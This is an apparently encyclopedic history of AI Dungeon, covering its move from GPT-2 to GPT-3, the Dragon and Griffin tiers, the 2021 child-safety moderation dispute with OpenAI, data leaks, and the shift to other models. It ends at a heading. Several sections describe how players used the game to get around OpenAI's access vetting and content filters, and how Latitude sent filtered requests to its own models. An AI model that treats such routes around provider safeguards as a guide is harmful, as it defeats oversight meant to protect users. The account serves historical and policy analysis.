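# AI Dungeon's Dragon and Griffin models: how a game gave players GPT-3 and then moved to other models

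## How AI Dungeon came to run on GPT-3

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model, a program that continues any text it receives, writes the story in response to what the player types. Nick Walton made the first version in 2019 as a student at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, and Latitude, the startup he founded with his brother Alan, has run the game since. In July 2020 Latitude connected it to GPT-3, then the newest and largest language model from the San Francisco company OpenAI. OpenAI was vetting people before giving them direct access to GPT-3, but AI Dungeon players needed only a subscription, and they could use a smaller version of the model without one. In 2021 OpenAI demanded tighter control of content, players revolted over the filter that followed, and Latitude moved the game to models from other makers. The episode was an early test of whether a developer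 can control what people do with a model by keeping it on its own servers and selling access.

### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model takes some text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it has a sentence or a paragraph. Walton explained to Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that this is enough to run a game because a model that has learned to predict words from a huge amount of text can also predict events, for instance that someone who gets stabbed might die.

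The model makes its predictions using parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. After this training, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that its output more closely matches the style and subject of those texts.

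An ordinary adventure game stores a map, an inventory and a list of who is alive. The model behind AI Dungeon tracked none of these, according to *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games. It worked only from its context, the recent text included in the calculation. When a character's name dropped out of the context, the model could invent another. Much of Latitude's later work on the game involved fitting more of the right text into the context along with the player's latest move.

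### The game on GPT-2

Walton had the idea at a hackathon in March 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers, and liked that a human dungeon master can respond to anything the players try. He built a digital dungeon master using a small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The model generated both the story and a menu of actions for the player, and the results were close to gibberish. One option in a surviving sample is "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance." A couple of thousand people still played the game.

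Larger versions of GPT-2 existed, but OpenAI was holding them back. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had been unsure whether people would use the model for things like phishing emails, so it released one size at a time and watched for misuse. It saw no significant misuse, and in November 2019 it published the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights. Anyone with the hardware could then run the full model without asking OpenAI.

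Walton did so within weeks. AI Dungeon (2019) announced the second version on 5 December, crediting the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the sponsorship of a BYU laboratory. Walton had fine-tuned the model on about 30 megabytes of text from an online forum for choose-your-own-adventure stories. According to *Here Be Dragons*, a short article on the game, the program gave the model the opening premise and the player's previous ten prompts at every turn, and penalised words the model had already used, because GPT-2 tended to repeat itself. A free text field replaced the menu. Code around the model rewrote the player's input in the second person and cut off unfinished sentences at the end of the output.

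The game drew 100,000 players in its first week, and the cost of their downloads nearly ended it. Walton had released it through Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's machines, and each new session downloaded the 5-gigabyte model again. Harris reports charges of over $20,000 within a few days. 50 Years of Text Games puts the final bill at $50,000 in three days, at 30 or 40 cents a download, and says Walton and the laboratory agreed that something had to change when it reached $20,000. At those rates, $50,000 would cover between 125,000 and 170,000 downloads, which is plausible for 100,000 players. Walton took the game offline, and volunteers set up a way for players to share the file with each other.

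He then turned the project into a business, Latitude, which put the game on the web and on phones, kept a free version, and planned a paid one to cover server costs. OpenAI had no part in this. It had no contract with Walton, could not see what players typed, and could not take the model back.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights. Instead, from 11 June it offered an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets the continuation back. Customers pay to use the model but don't get a copy of it. OpenAI had still not released another open language model by April 2025, when its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for one and called it "our first since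 GPT-2" (quoted in Willison 2025).

In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open models. Selling access would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used them without a hosted service. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

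The second reason, the model's size, was valid. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, seventy times the size of the file that had run up the download bill in 2019, and no player could have run it at home. That is a reason to offer a hosted service, but OpenAI could have offered one and also published the weights. The decision to withhold them rests on money and misuse, the two reasons that OpenAI repeated when it looked back in 2024.

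The API let OpenAI control, among other things, who had access. The launch post at the end of July 2020 described a private beta, open on request, whose users OpenAI had "individually vetted". OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021.

OpenAI's July text promised usage guidelines, which were still being written, and did not mention approving applications before launch. OpenAI (2020) revised the post on 18 September to require a "production review" before any application could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky and open-ended the application was, and how the developer planned to address misuse. The threshold for review was low, at least later on. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter for developers, puts it at more than five users, including colleagues, and warns that OpenAI could revoke the access key of anyone who launched without approval.

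OpenAI could also require a tool to use its content filter, a program that flags or blocks text judged to break a rule, as a condition of approval. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted a rule that OpenAI would "sometimes" approve a tool for summarising text if the input was limited to a paragraph of 150 tokens and the filter excluded output it classed as unsafe.

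OpenAI could monitor the traffic because every prompt and reply passed through its machines, but it still had to build a system to read it. The September post listed active monitoring among the measures that could make an application safer. The system that eventually detected AI Dungeon's problem was new in the spring of 2021, nine months after GPT-3 went into the game.

OpenAI could enforce all of these by cutting a customer off. In July it said it would do so for uses that caused physical or mental harm, such as harassment, deception, radicalisation and spam. In September it added applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users", which made customers answerable for what their own users did.

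OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, "but not Latitude", according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Wired gives no reason for the exemption. Latitude had early access, and its product was live two months before the September rules appeared, so it may have joined before OpenAI had decided what to require. OpenAI also had a use for the game, which it cited in marketing materials as an example of what its technology could do. The only filtering was Latitude's own optional "safe mode", which screened out suggestions containing certain words.

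The exemption looks odd because AI Dungeon closely fit OpenAI's own description of the applications most open to misuse. In its September post, OpenAI singled out open-ended applications as especially prone to misuse and defined them by "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts".

### Dragon and Griffin

Latitude announced the new model on 14 July 2020, about a month after the API opened. In AI Dungeon's post on the upgrade, Walton wrote that the company had spent several weeks working with OpenAI. It had fine-tuned the model on data from the game, collected feedback, and run A/B tests, which compare two versions by giving them to different groups of players. Latitude named the result Dragon and offered it only to premium subscribers. Walton told Publishers Weekly that players in the tests could tell very clearly when they had been switched to GPT-3,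 and that many offered to pay for it.

A Premium subscription, which included Dragon, cost $10 a month. Sotala (2020) noted in *GPT-3 space opera* that new subscribers got the first week free and had to turn Dragon on in the settings. Latitude's help page *Why is the Dragon model only available to Premium users?* gives running costs as the reason for the paywall. Subscribing was still much easier than going through OpenAI's vetting, and Walton (2020) soon noticed people using the game to test GPT-3.

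By most accounts the stories were much better. Sotala had found the older game amusing, but its stories quickly became incoherent. With Dragon, he typed an opening about a prince in an imperial starfleet and stayed in character. The model added an unidentified ship that turned out to carry the Empire's own space marines, a captain who explained their mission, a crew list with 187 marines, and an order from the Emperor to settle the question of authority. Sotala mostly left the output alone, apart from deleting a few lines from the end of a passage or asking for more.

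Transcripts like this are weak evidence, because people post the good ones, and Walton admitted that the sample in his announcement was "slightly cherry picked". A test by Janelle Shane, a researcher who writes about AI, is somewhat better evidence. She had played the December 2019 version as a goose, and did so again in July 2020. The new version was much better at keeping track of her wings and beak and the fact that she flew. Latitude had made other changes in those months, including how much of the story went into the context, so the larger model may not explain all of the improvement.

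Griffin, the free tier, changed models in the same month. Walton did not mention the change when he announced Dragon, but he confirmed on Twitter that free players now had a smaller version of GPT-3. Which version they had is undocumented. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and at first did not disclose how large each was. The research group EleutherAI later estimated the sizes by comparing the models' test scores with those in OpenAI's paper. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, ada scored 43.4%, close to the 43.6% of the paper's 350-million-parameter model, and curie scored 68.5%, close to the 67.4% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI estimated babbage at about 1.3 billion parameters.

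Griffin, the model free players used, had more than four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model it replaced if it ran on curie, but less than a quarter as many if it ran on ada.

Both tiers now depended on a model that OpenAI could alter at any time, whereas the GPT-2 version had run from a file that Latitude held itself. Within weeks, at the end of July, the stories suddenly got worse. In a Reddit thread started by the user PurdSurv, subscribers complained that Dragon forgot the plot every few moves. One player went to visit a king and became the king, and another's wizard died in the opening scene. Griffin's players reported the same decline. Walton replied that the cause seemed to be "an engine change that OpenAI did", and Latitude's patch notes said the company was working with OpenAI on a fix. Some players soon reported that the game was back to normal.

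## Reaching GPT-3 through the game, and how far it was the same model

### A text box for any purpose

A new game of AI Dungeon began with a menu of settings such as fantasy or mystery. The sixth option, "custom", let players write their own opening, which did not have to be a story. The game would add another answer to a list of questions and answers, or continue an interview that a player had started. OpenAI's API worked in much the same way for people OpenAI had vetted.

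In the summer of 2020, many people without API access used the game to reach GPT-3. Forum users recommended Dragon to each other as something to try until OpenAI gave them access. Sotala had seen other people's transcripts, but found it quite different, even scary, to type in random things and get fitting replies. Some players staged therapy sessions, and others had the game respond to philosophers' essays about GPT-3. Emily Bellavia wrote a fantasy novel with the game, and said in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) that hobbyists and amateur writers should take advantage of the technology.

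One of the better-documented tests is an interview about ethics in Harth (2020), *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*. Harth typed an introduction to Amalia Torres, a fictional philanthropist and utilitarian who gives brief, precise answers. After two easier questions, the interviewer asked her which of two buttons he should press: button A, which kills ten random people, or button B, which saves ten random children from malaria. Harth generated ten replies. Torres chose button B in seven and avoided the question in three. Harth then started again, pasted in the whole conversation as a single prompt, and generated ten more. Torres settled on button B in only one of these ("Button A...I mean button B") and advised pressing both in two.

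This was puzzling, because the text before the final answer was the same in both cases. Harth had retried the earlier questions to get good answers, so he repeated the test without retrying them. The replies after a dialogue got worse, with five for B and three for A, but the replies to the pasted version were still worse. Most were evasions, and one suggested killing all the children.

Other players found they could get better answers by taking a problem in steps. In the LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one player describes asking Dragon how to add a list of numbers by recursion, adding the first number to the sum of the rest. The model explained the first step badly, then recovered after further questions. The player split the job between two games, one returning the first number and the other keeping a running total. This worked for a short list, although the model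 struggled with large additions.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern credits API and AI Dungeon users with discovering in July 2020 that GPT-3 could solve multiplication problems if a fictional character worked through each step. It failed most of them when people asked for the answer outright. Researchers later studied the technique under the name "chain of thought". Gwern's explanation is that the model has no working memory except the text it has already written, so it has to guess when it answers immediately. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and small gains in the reliability of each step add up to a large gain overall. A five-step problem comes out right 59% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 95% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

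A reader tried to reproduce the recursion example by pasting the opening question into a custom game on Dragon, but failed. The reply was an instruction to find out which item was "at the top of that list". The author suggested that the reader had given up too soon after the first response.

### Walton's statement of 2 August 2020

Walton (nickwalton00, 2020) gave the likely reason on Twitter, where he warned that the game was a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. Whenever a player submitted a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first passage after it, before the player took any action. GPT-3 took over on the next turn.

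Latitude used GPT-2 to generate the first output after a custom prompt "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API". A basic API request consists of a prompt and a continuation, and a custom prompt with its first output had the same form. Using GPT-2 for that output made the game much less useful as a free substitute for the API and barely affected people who wanted to play.

From the second output on, players had GPT-3, but with several changes. Latitude had fine-tuned it on text adventures, whereas API users had the raw model. Gwern (2020) noted in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* that OpenAI did not yet let API users train the model in any way. Fine-tuning on adventures makes a model more likely to tell a story when the player wants a correct answer. One player offered a character called Bob $1,000 to learn some simple tasks, then asked him how many letters there were in "apple". Bob answered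 six, and the game narrated that he was right and that the player had handed over the money.

Latitude had also tuned the settings that control how the program picks among likely tokens, and it disabled some tokens, either to improve the output or to make it safer. Walton did not say which tokens. Dragon could not produce a correct answer that needed a disabled token, no matter how high a probability GPT-3 gave that token. Latitude also trimmed the outputs, for example by cutting trailing sentences. The game sent only about the last 1,000 tokens of context, although GPT-3 could take 2,048.

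A paying customer objected that he had bought the premium version specifically to get GPT-3, and asked where Latitude had disclosed any of this. AI Dungeon's announcement had described Dragon as "a GPT-3 based model" and mentioned the fine-tuning, but not GPT-2. Walton replied that GPT-2 handled "an extremely small number of requests" and that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3". Another user thought Latitude should state this explicitly, because more of the GPT-3 demonstrations that user was seeing came from AI Dungeon than from the official API. Walton agreed to add a notice.

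Walton's defence was reasonable for ordinary play, because GPT-2 wrote only the first passage in a custom story of 100. But people who pasted in a question and judged GPT-3 by the first reply were reading GPT-2, and they were the most likely to publish their results.

The statement also explains most of Harth's puzzle. Harth meant to compare two ways of reaching the same point in a conversation, but accidentally compared two models. GPT-2 wrote all ten replies to the pasted conversation. In the dialogue version, GPT-2 answered only the first of the easier questions, and GPT-3 answered the question about the buttons.

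### Following one prompt through the game

Answers about the Titanic show how much these changes could matter. On 27 July, skybrian (2020) posted a prompt in *GPT3 (AI Dungeon) on the Titanic* with five sample questions and answers, such as who was president in 1982 and what 2 + 3 is. The prompt ended with the question of how many people were on the Titanic.

None of the 21 answers gave the usual estimate of about 2,224 people aboard the Titanic. Six began with "None". Five gave the number as eight, and most of those mentioned the death of Rose DeWitt Bukater, the heroine of the 1997 film. Another six gave about 1,500 or a range of 1,500 to 1,800, which is closer to the number who died.

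In further runs, skybrian ended the opening prompt with "What was the Titanic?", kept a sensible answer about a luxury liner, and later in the exchange asked for the number of people. Ten of the eleven answers were now 2,224 or 2,228.

Walton's account fits this pattern well, with GPT-2 answering straight after the prompt and GPT-3 later. This is still an inference, because skybrian did not record which tier the answers came from or exactly how each was produced. The later question also followed a description of the ship and specified "when it sank", either of which may have helped.

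The other changes had less effect on this prompt. The model kept to the question-and-answer format, so the five examples seem to have outweighed the fine-tuning on adventures. It also wrote new questions, including one about the author of *Winnie the Pooh*. The disabled tokens evidently did not stop it from writing 2,228. Trimming could hardly hurt a one-number answer, but it could remove the conclusion of an answer that takes several sentences to work out.

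The shorter context would have mattered only in a long session. If the sample questions take up 100 tokens and each further question and answer takes 30, the first sample starts to drop out of the game's context after about 30 exchanges, compared with about 65 for the full 2,048 tokens. Once the samples are gone, only the recent exchanges indicate what kind of answer the player wants.

### What a result in Dragon could show about GPT-3

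Gwern argued in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* that sampling from a model "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", because a failure may come from the prompt or the settings. This applied even more to Dragon, where a failure might also come from GPT-2, the fine-tuning, a disabled token or the missing half of the context.

There is some direct evidence that the game's failures did not carry over to GPT-3. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of claims that GPT-3 understood what it wrote, wanted to test its common sense, but OpenAI refused them access. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) describes how they first tried their questions on AI Dungeon and discarded those it answered reasonably. They wrote many of the questions in the second person because the game worked better that way. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, then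 ran the tests on GPT-3 itself.

Of the 157 tests, GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. In one failure, someone absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis call the totals "essentially meaningless" as a measure of GPT-3, since they had designed the questions to be hard and kept only those the game got wrong. The 71 passes are still informative about the game, because they show that GPT-3 gave reasonable continuations in nearly half of the tests AI Dungeon had failed. Chance accounts for some of the difference, and Marcus and Davis did not say which tier they had used, but the game's failures did not reliably predict GPT-3's.

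A success in Dragon was better evidence, as long as it came after the first output. If Dragon could solve a problem, so could GPT-3 with some extra training on adventure stories, and those stories are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. But it was hard to know how much the player had contributed. Mitchell (2022), in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, describes the row of buttons above the text box for editing, undoing and retrying the latest output, which made the player something like a co-author. A transcript normally didn't show how often the player had used them. Even if the model picks between two possible answers at random, a player who retries until the answer is right will succeed within three attempts seven times out of eight. One player who posted a set of striking answers in July admitted that the game had given the opposite answers just as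 often.

Results also depended on when a player tested the model. When OpenAI changed the engine at the end of July, one player in PurdSurv's thread ran five standard fantasy scenarios, and his character died within three actions in four of them. Another player, who had just started a free trial, noticed nothing wrong. Latitude had also mistakenly reduced a memory limit in the game around the same time, so OpenAI's change may not explain the whole decline. Somebody who first tried Dragon that week could easily have underestimated GPT-3, and could not check which version they were using.

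### Which of OpenAI's controls still worked

The game clearly let people get around OpenAI's individual vetting. After OpenAI turned Marcus and Davis down, they tried their questions on a version of its model through AI Dungeon. Summers-Stay could also run other people's prompts through his own access, but that took a willing person with an account, while the game was open to anyone. OpenAI's pre-launch review came too late to make a difference that summer.

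Players also avoided OpenAI's content filters because of Latitude's exemption. That left only the game's optional safe mode and whatever protection the disabled tokens gave. Latitude's use of GPT-2 for the first output restricted access to the API model for only one passage and did not restrict the subject matter.

OpenAI kept control of GPT-3. Players couldn't copy the model or run it elsewhere, and when the stories got worse at the end of July, they had to wait for a fix. OpenAI could also still monitor what players wrote, even though it had never vetted them, because their text reached its servers.

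OpenAI also kept the power to cut off access. It could withdraw GPT-3 from the whole game, or threaten to, but it would have needed Latitude's help to stop a particular player, because Latitude was its customer and ran the players' accounts.

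## OpenAI's new requirements and the moderation dispute of 2021

In April 2021 OpenAI asked Latitude to act against players who were using the game to generate sexual content involving minors. Latitude responded with a hastily made filter and a plan for staff to read flagged stories, and many players turned against the company.

AI Dungeon's content problems began before it used GPT-3. Wired reports that Walton was acknowledging complaints about unwanted sexual material within days of the December 2019 launch, although Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates the problems to the arrival of GPT-3. In the first months players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude banned players when it learned they had used the game to generate such scenes, but it mostly left private play alone. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company was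 less interested in clamping down than in helping players avoid content they did not want to see.

OpenAI's published rules did not clearly cover the matter. The grounds for ending access that it listed in September 2020 did not mention sexual content of any kind. The closest rule prohibited applications with too few guardrails on what their users did.

### Two accounts of how it began

OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed the content in April, and that OpenAI had pressed Latitude to act at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions were hard, "but not this one".

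Latitude gave a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a help page it wrote after changing suppliers. According to the page, Latitude noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children and approached OpenAI to discuss the problem. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material, a decision Latitude says it agreed with.

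Both accounts could be true if Latitude found the published stories first and OpenAI's monitoring turned up private ones later. But what Latitude said in 2021 fits OpenAI's version better. Its spokesperson told Wired that the company was working on "necessary changes" after OpenAI's recent warning, and the article doesn't mention Latitude approaching OpenAI earlier.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed its policy that spring. Utah Business reported that the content violated existing terms. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the company added a section of content guidelines on 15 November 2021, nearly seven months after the dispute began, although it could have given Latitude a new rule privately before then. OpenAI admitted in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it "did not have clear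 policies on the subject". It did not name AI Dungeon, but the admission makes Latitude's claim of a new rule more believable.

Latitude says OpenAI gave it the choice of building its own filter in a very short time or adopting OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence. OpenAI's filters would have removed much of what people played the game for. Latitude could hardly refuse both, because OpenAI was its only supplier of language models and, as Latitude put it, "The risk of getting shut down was real." Latitude built its own filter.

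By early May, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that Latitude had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, which ended its earlier exemption. In a mid-August update quoted by Techdirt, Latitude still described how OpenAI's filter blocked people from playing.

### The filter of late April

Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April as a test, without telling anyone. According to Utah Business, players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in some of their sexual stories. They speculated about censorship and soon worked out that the message appeared in stories involving minors or bestiality.

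In a blog post the next day, Latitude said the test was meant to stop players from creating child sexual abuse material, which it defined to include suggestive content about minors and fantasy content that sexualised characters who appeared to be minors. It promised to keep supporting other adult content, violence and profanity. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes Latitude's admission in the post that the unannounced test had caught players and moderators off guard.

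The software flagged text and could stop the story. Latitude staff reviewed flagged passages to improve the system, enforce the company's policies and comply with the law. Latitude said on the chat service Discord that reviewers would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might read the player's other stories if it looked right. The first version also banned some accounts automatically, and Latitude later conceded that some of these bans were mistakes.

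The best-known error was a warning triggered by the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Another player told Vice that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word. When the same player played as a mother, the filter prevented the model from mentioning her children and blocked her from hugging them goodbye before work. Techdirt describes the filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases. One would expect these mistakes from a program that matches words without using their context, because it would treat "8-year-old" as a child's age even when the next word is "laptop".

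The filter also missed passages it should have flagged, and players posted screenshots of them. Screen Rant (2021) wrote that the system mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception, but did not say how many stories it based this on. Players' screenshots are not a reliable measure of the error rate either, because people post the absurd cases. Walton told Vice that the flags its reporter asked about were errors, and that Latitude was working on a way for players to report them.

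### Bans for text the model wrote

Some players lost their accounts over passages the model had written. The context included the model's earlier output, so a forbidden passage from the model could easily become part of the player's next request. A commenter under Techdirt's article described being caught this way and said that players who submitted AI-generated text got an automatic ban. Latitude later confirmed that it had banned some players for content they did not write, but did not explain the technical cause.

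Players' suspicions about the stories that Latitude had used for fine-tuning were at least partly right. Community members found unsafe material in the stories, and Latitude admitted that it should have screened them before training. It removed the material and trained a new model.

The new model still produced unsafe content. Latitude says it found on further review that OpenAI's base model, GPT-3 before Latitude's fine-tuning, "also contained unsafe data". It does not say how it established this. Latitude could not inspect GPT-3's parameters, but it could have seen what the model wrote without the fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 lessons that it had first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project, and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It did not say what kinds of text remained.

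Retraining on clean adventure stories could not have solved the problem if Latitude is right that some of the unsafe material was in GPT-3's original training data, which only OpenAI could change. Latitude could filter the model's output, but it was punishing players for some of the text the model generated.

### Players' objections and Latitude's replies

The players quoted in the press mainly objected that staff could read private stories. Few defended the content Latitude was trying to stop. One player, who went by Mimi and claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. Mimi and others accepted that Latitude should police what players published, but a private story had no audience except the player.

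Some players used the game for personal stories that they considered private. One man told Vice that he used it to explore sexual fantasies that his wife did not share. Another player, CabbieCat, compared the new policy to "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". CabbieCat had used the game to work through experiences of childhood sexual assault, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at any time.

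Others worried that the filtering might expand. On the day of the test, a Discord user argued that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that Latitude could then extend its enforcement arbitrarily. Latitude's promise to keep allowing other adult content addressed this concern, but OpenAI's rules later made it impossible to keep on GPT-3.

At the time, Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. He said that Latitude would take responsibility for its mistakes, and described the dispute as the tension between user freedom and community safety that every technology company faces. Utah Business found that Latitude did nothing to address the community's concerns for three weeks after the first blog post. The game's rating on Google's app store had fallen from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, and some players were leaving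 for new competitors such as NovelAI.

In its later explanation, Latitude is more apologetic and places more of the responsibility on OpenAI. Latitude says it had to review stories by hand "to remain compliant with OpenAI", whereas the passage Vice quoted in 2021 cited only Latitude's own policies, the law and improvements to the filter. When explaining why it had delayed announcing a leak, Latitude also said that OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time. This requirement may also help explain Latitude's silence in May.

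### What the exposed stories showed

Two days after the test began, a security researcher called AetherDevSecOps announced that a flaw had exposed every unpublished story in the game. The report, reposted as Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), also analyzed what people typed. The researcher had told Latitude about the flaw on 19 April and waited for a fix before publishing. The researcher had found the same flaw once before and meant the report to put public pressure on the company.

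The researcher had collected all 343,000 adventures that players created from 15 to 18 April. He or she then excluded multiplayer games, opening prompts, copied adventures and everything the model had written, and counted no more than five adventures per player. This left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player inputs.

The researcher used word lists to classify the adventures. An adventure counted as explicit if the player typed a word that the researcher considered exclusively sexual. It counted as NSFW ("not safe for work") if it contained either such a word or a more ambiguous one. By this method, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3%, including the explicit ones, were NSFW.

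Both percentages could be too low or too high. The researcher called them lower bounds because the lists were incomplete, and a longer list would catch more adventures. But the existing list could also catch too many. An average adventure in the sample had about 21 player inputs, and one ambiguous word in any of them, perhaps an insult in a tavern brawl, was enough to label the whole adventure NSFW. The explicit figure is less vulnerable to this, although a story with one sexual word may not be sexual. The method also missed any story in which only the model wrote sexual text.

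Vice's summary, that roughly half of the game's content was porn, therefore goes well beyond the data. So does the researcher's own reference to "almost half of the userbase", because the analysis counted adventures rather than people. The analysis also gave no figure for content involving minors, which the filter was meant to detect.

If Latitude had adopted OpenAI's ban on sexual content, its filter would probably have interrupted about a third of all adventures. Human review was a heavy burden for a company with 20 employees because of the volume of text. The sample alone contained nearly a million player inputs a day, so a filter that wrongly flagged one input in a thousand would have produced about a thousand false alarms a day.

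Latitude took much longer to notify players. Gizmodo Australia (2021) reported on its notice nearly six months after the exposure. The researcher had obtained usernames and stories, including unpublished ones, but no passwords or email addresses. Latitude said at the time that it had needed an extensive review to work out whose data was involved. It later conceded in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* that it had taken too long. As far as Latitude knew, only the researcher had used the flaw.

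### The contractor leak

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude says it traced the excerpts to a company called Taskup, which it had never hired, and asked OpenAI whether it recognized the name.

OpenAI investigated and found that its data-labelling vendor was using Taskup. Data labellers read text samples and mark what they contain, so that developers can train or test an automatic classifier. The person responsible for the leak was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Some of that text came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude says it neither knew that OpenAI was sharing this text nor gave permission. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

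The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it, but Latitude thought a player might have typed real names and places into a story. Latitude delayed telling players about the leak, partly because of legal advice about European data-protection reports and partly because it was waiting for OpenAI's permission.

A month earlier, Walton had told Vice that a Latitude developer reviewed the cases the system found. His account was incomplete, apparently because he did not know that OpenAI had passed some of the players' text to a vendor, which used another company's workers to read it. Latitude could not have promised players that their private stories would go unread, even if it had never opened one itself.

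### From human review to the Walls Approach

In August 2021, Latitude ended manual review and agreed with OpenAI to send flagged requests to Latitude's own models. It later replaced the April system with what it calls the Walls Approach, which limits what the model can write without punishing the player.

AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several possible replies to each input. If one fails the filter, the player can get another. The player sees a message with suggestions for continuing only if none passes. The filter targets content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Triggering it does not affect the player's account, and no human reviews the case. Latitude still moderates what players publish.

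This makes false positives much less harmful. If a filter wrongly rejected one harmless reply in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject three replies in a row only once in a thousand turns. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, since every reply in a story about a mother and her children is likely to mention children. But the worst result is an interrupted story, whereas in April 2021 a false positive could lead to a ban and a stranger reading the player's other games.

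Latitude also encrypts stored stories, but the model cannot process encrypted text, so the game has to decrypt the relevant part of a story before sending it.

### OpenAI's rules since the dispute

When OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list in November 2021, it banned all adult content, which it defined as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", from the API, with exceptions for sex education and wellness. This rule was stricter than anything OpenAI is known to have demanded in April. Customers could not knowingly generate such content or allow others to do so. OpenAI's reason was that its system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable use, which Latitude's filter had also struggled to do. OpenAI intended to allow acceptable use in some categories as its system improved.

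In the lessons it published in 2022, OpenAI wrote that its guidelines and detection systems had first focused on risks such as political disinformation and malware. Actual misuse was more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. By then OpenAI had built classifiers for erotic content and was using them to clean its training data and detect violations.

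As of late 2026, OpenAI prohibits using any of its services to sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers responsible for ensuring that their users comply with child-protection laws. Since 20 November 2026, a business that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models has also needed approval. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, an app that builds a model into its own features does not need approval for that reason alone. A game like AI Dungeon would presumably fall under this exception, although many people once used its text box to reach GPT-3.

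Users who ask OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, for material that sexualises children now see a warning and a referral to specialised support, and lose access for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). OpenAI has also considered allowing erotica for adults whose age it can verify. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that, after several postponements, the plan had no launch date in September 2026 and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

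## Griffin's move to GPT-J and Dragon's move to Jurassic-1

Latitude moved AI Dungeon off OpenAI's models gradually. In August 2021 it began sending some players' requests to models of its own. It then moved the free tier, Griffin, to GPT-J, an open-weights model. Around the end of 2021 it began moving the paid tier, Dragon, to Jurassic-1, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs that was about as large as GPT-3.

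### The rerouting of August 2021

Until mid-August, the game stopped when a request triggered OpenAI's filter. Under the new agreement with OpenAI, Latitude passed these requests to one of its own models, which wrote the next passage. In an update quoted by Techdirt, Latitude promised that players could continue "without broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". A sword fight or a sex scene between adults could therefore go ahead even if OpenAI's filter rejected it.

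This slowed the game for players, because Latitude's models took longer to process a request. Dragon subscribers probably got worse writing too. The Verge's *AI Dungeon's creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform* (2021) describes the substitute only as "a non-OpenAI algorithm", but every open-weights model Latitude could have used at the time was far smaller than GPT-3. The game could switch a Dragon story to a weaker model for one passage and then back. It had done something similar in 2020, when GPT-2 wrote the first passage after a custom prompt.

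### NovelAI and the new Griffin

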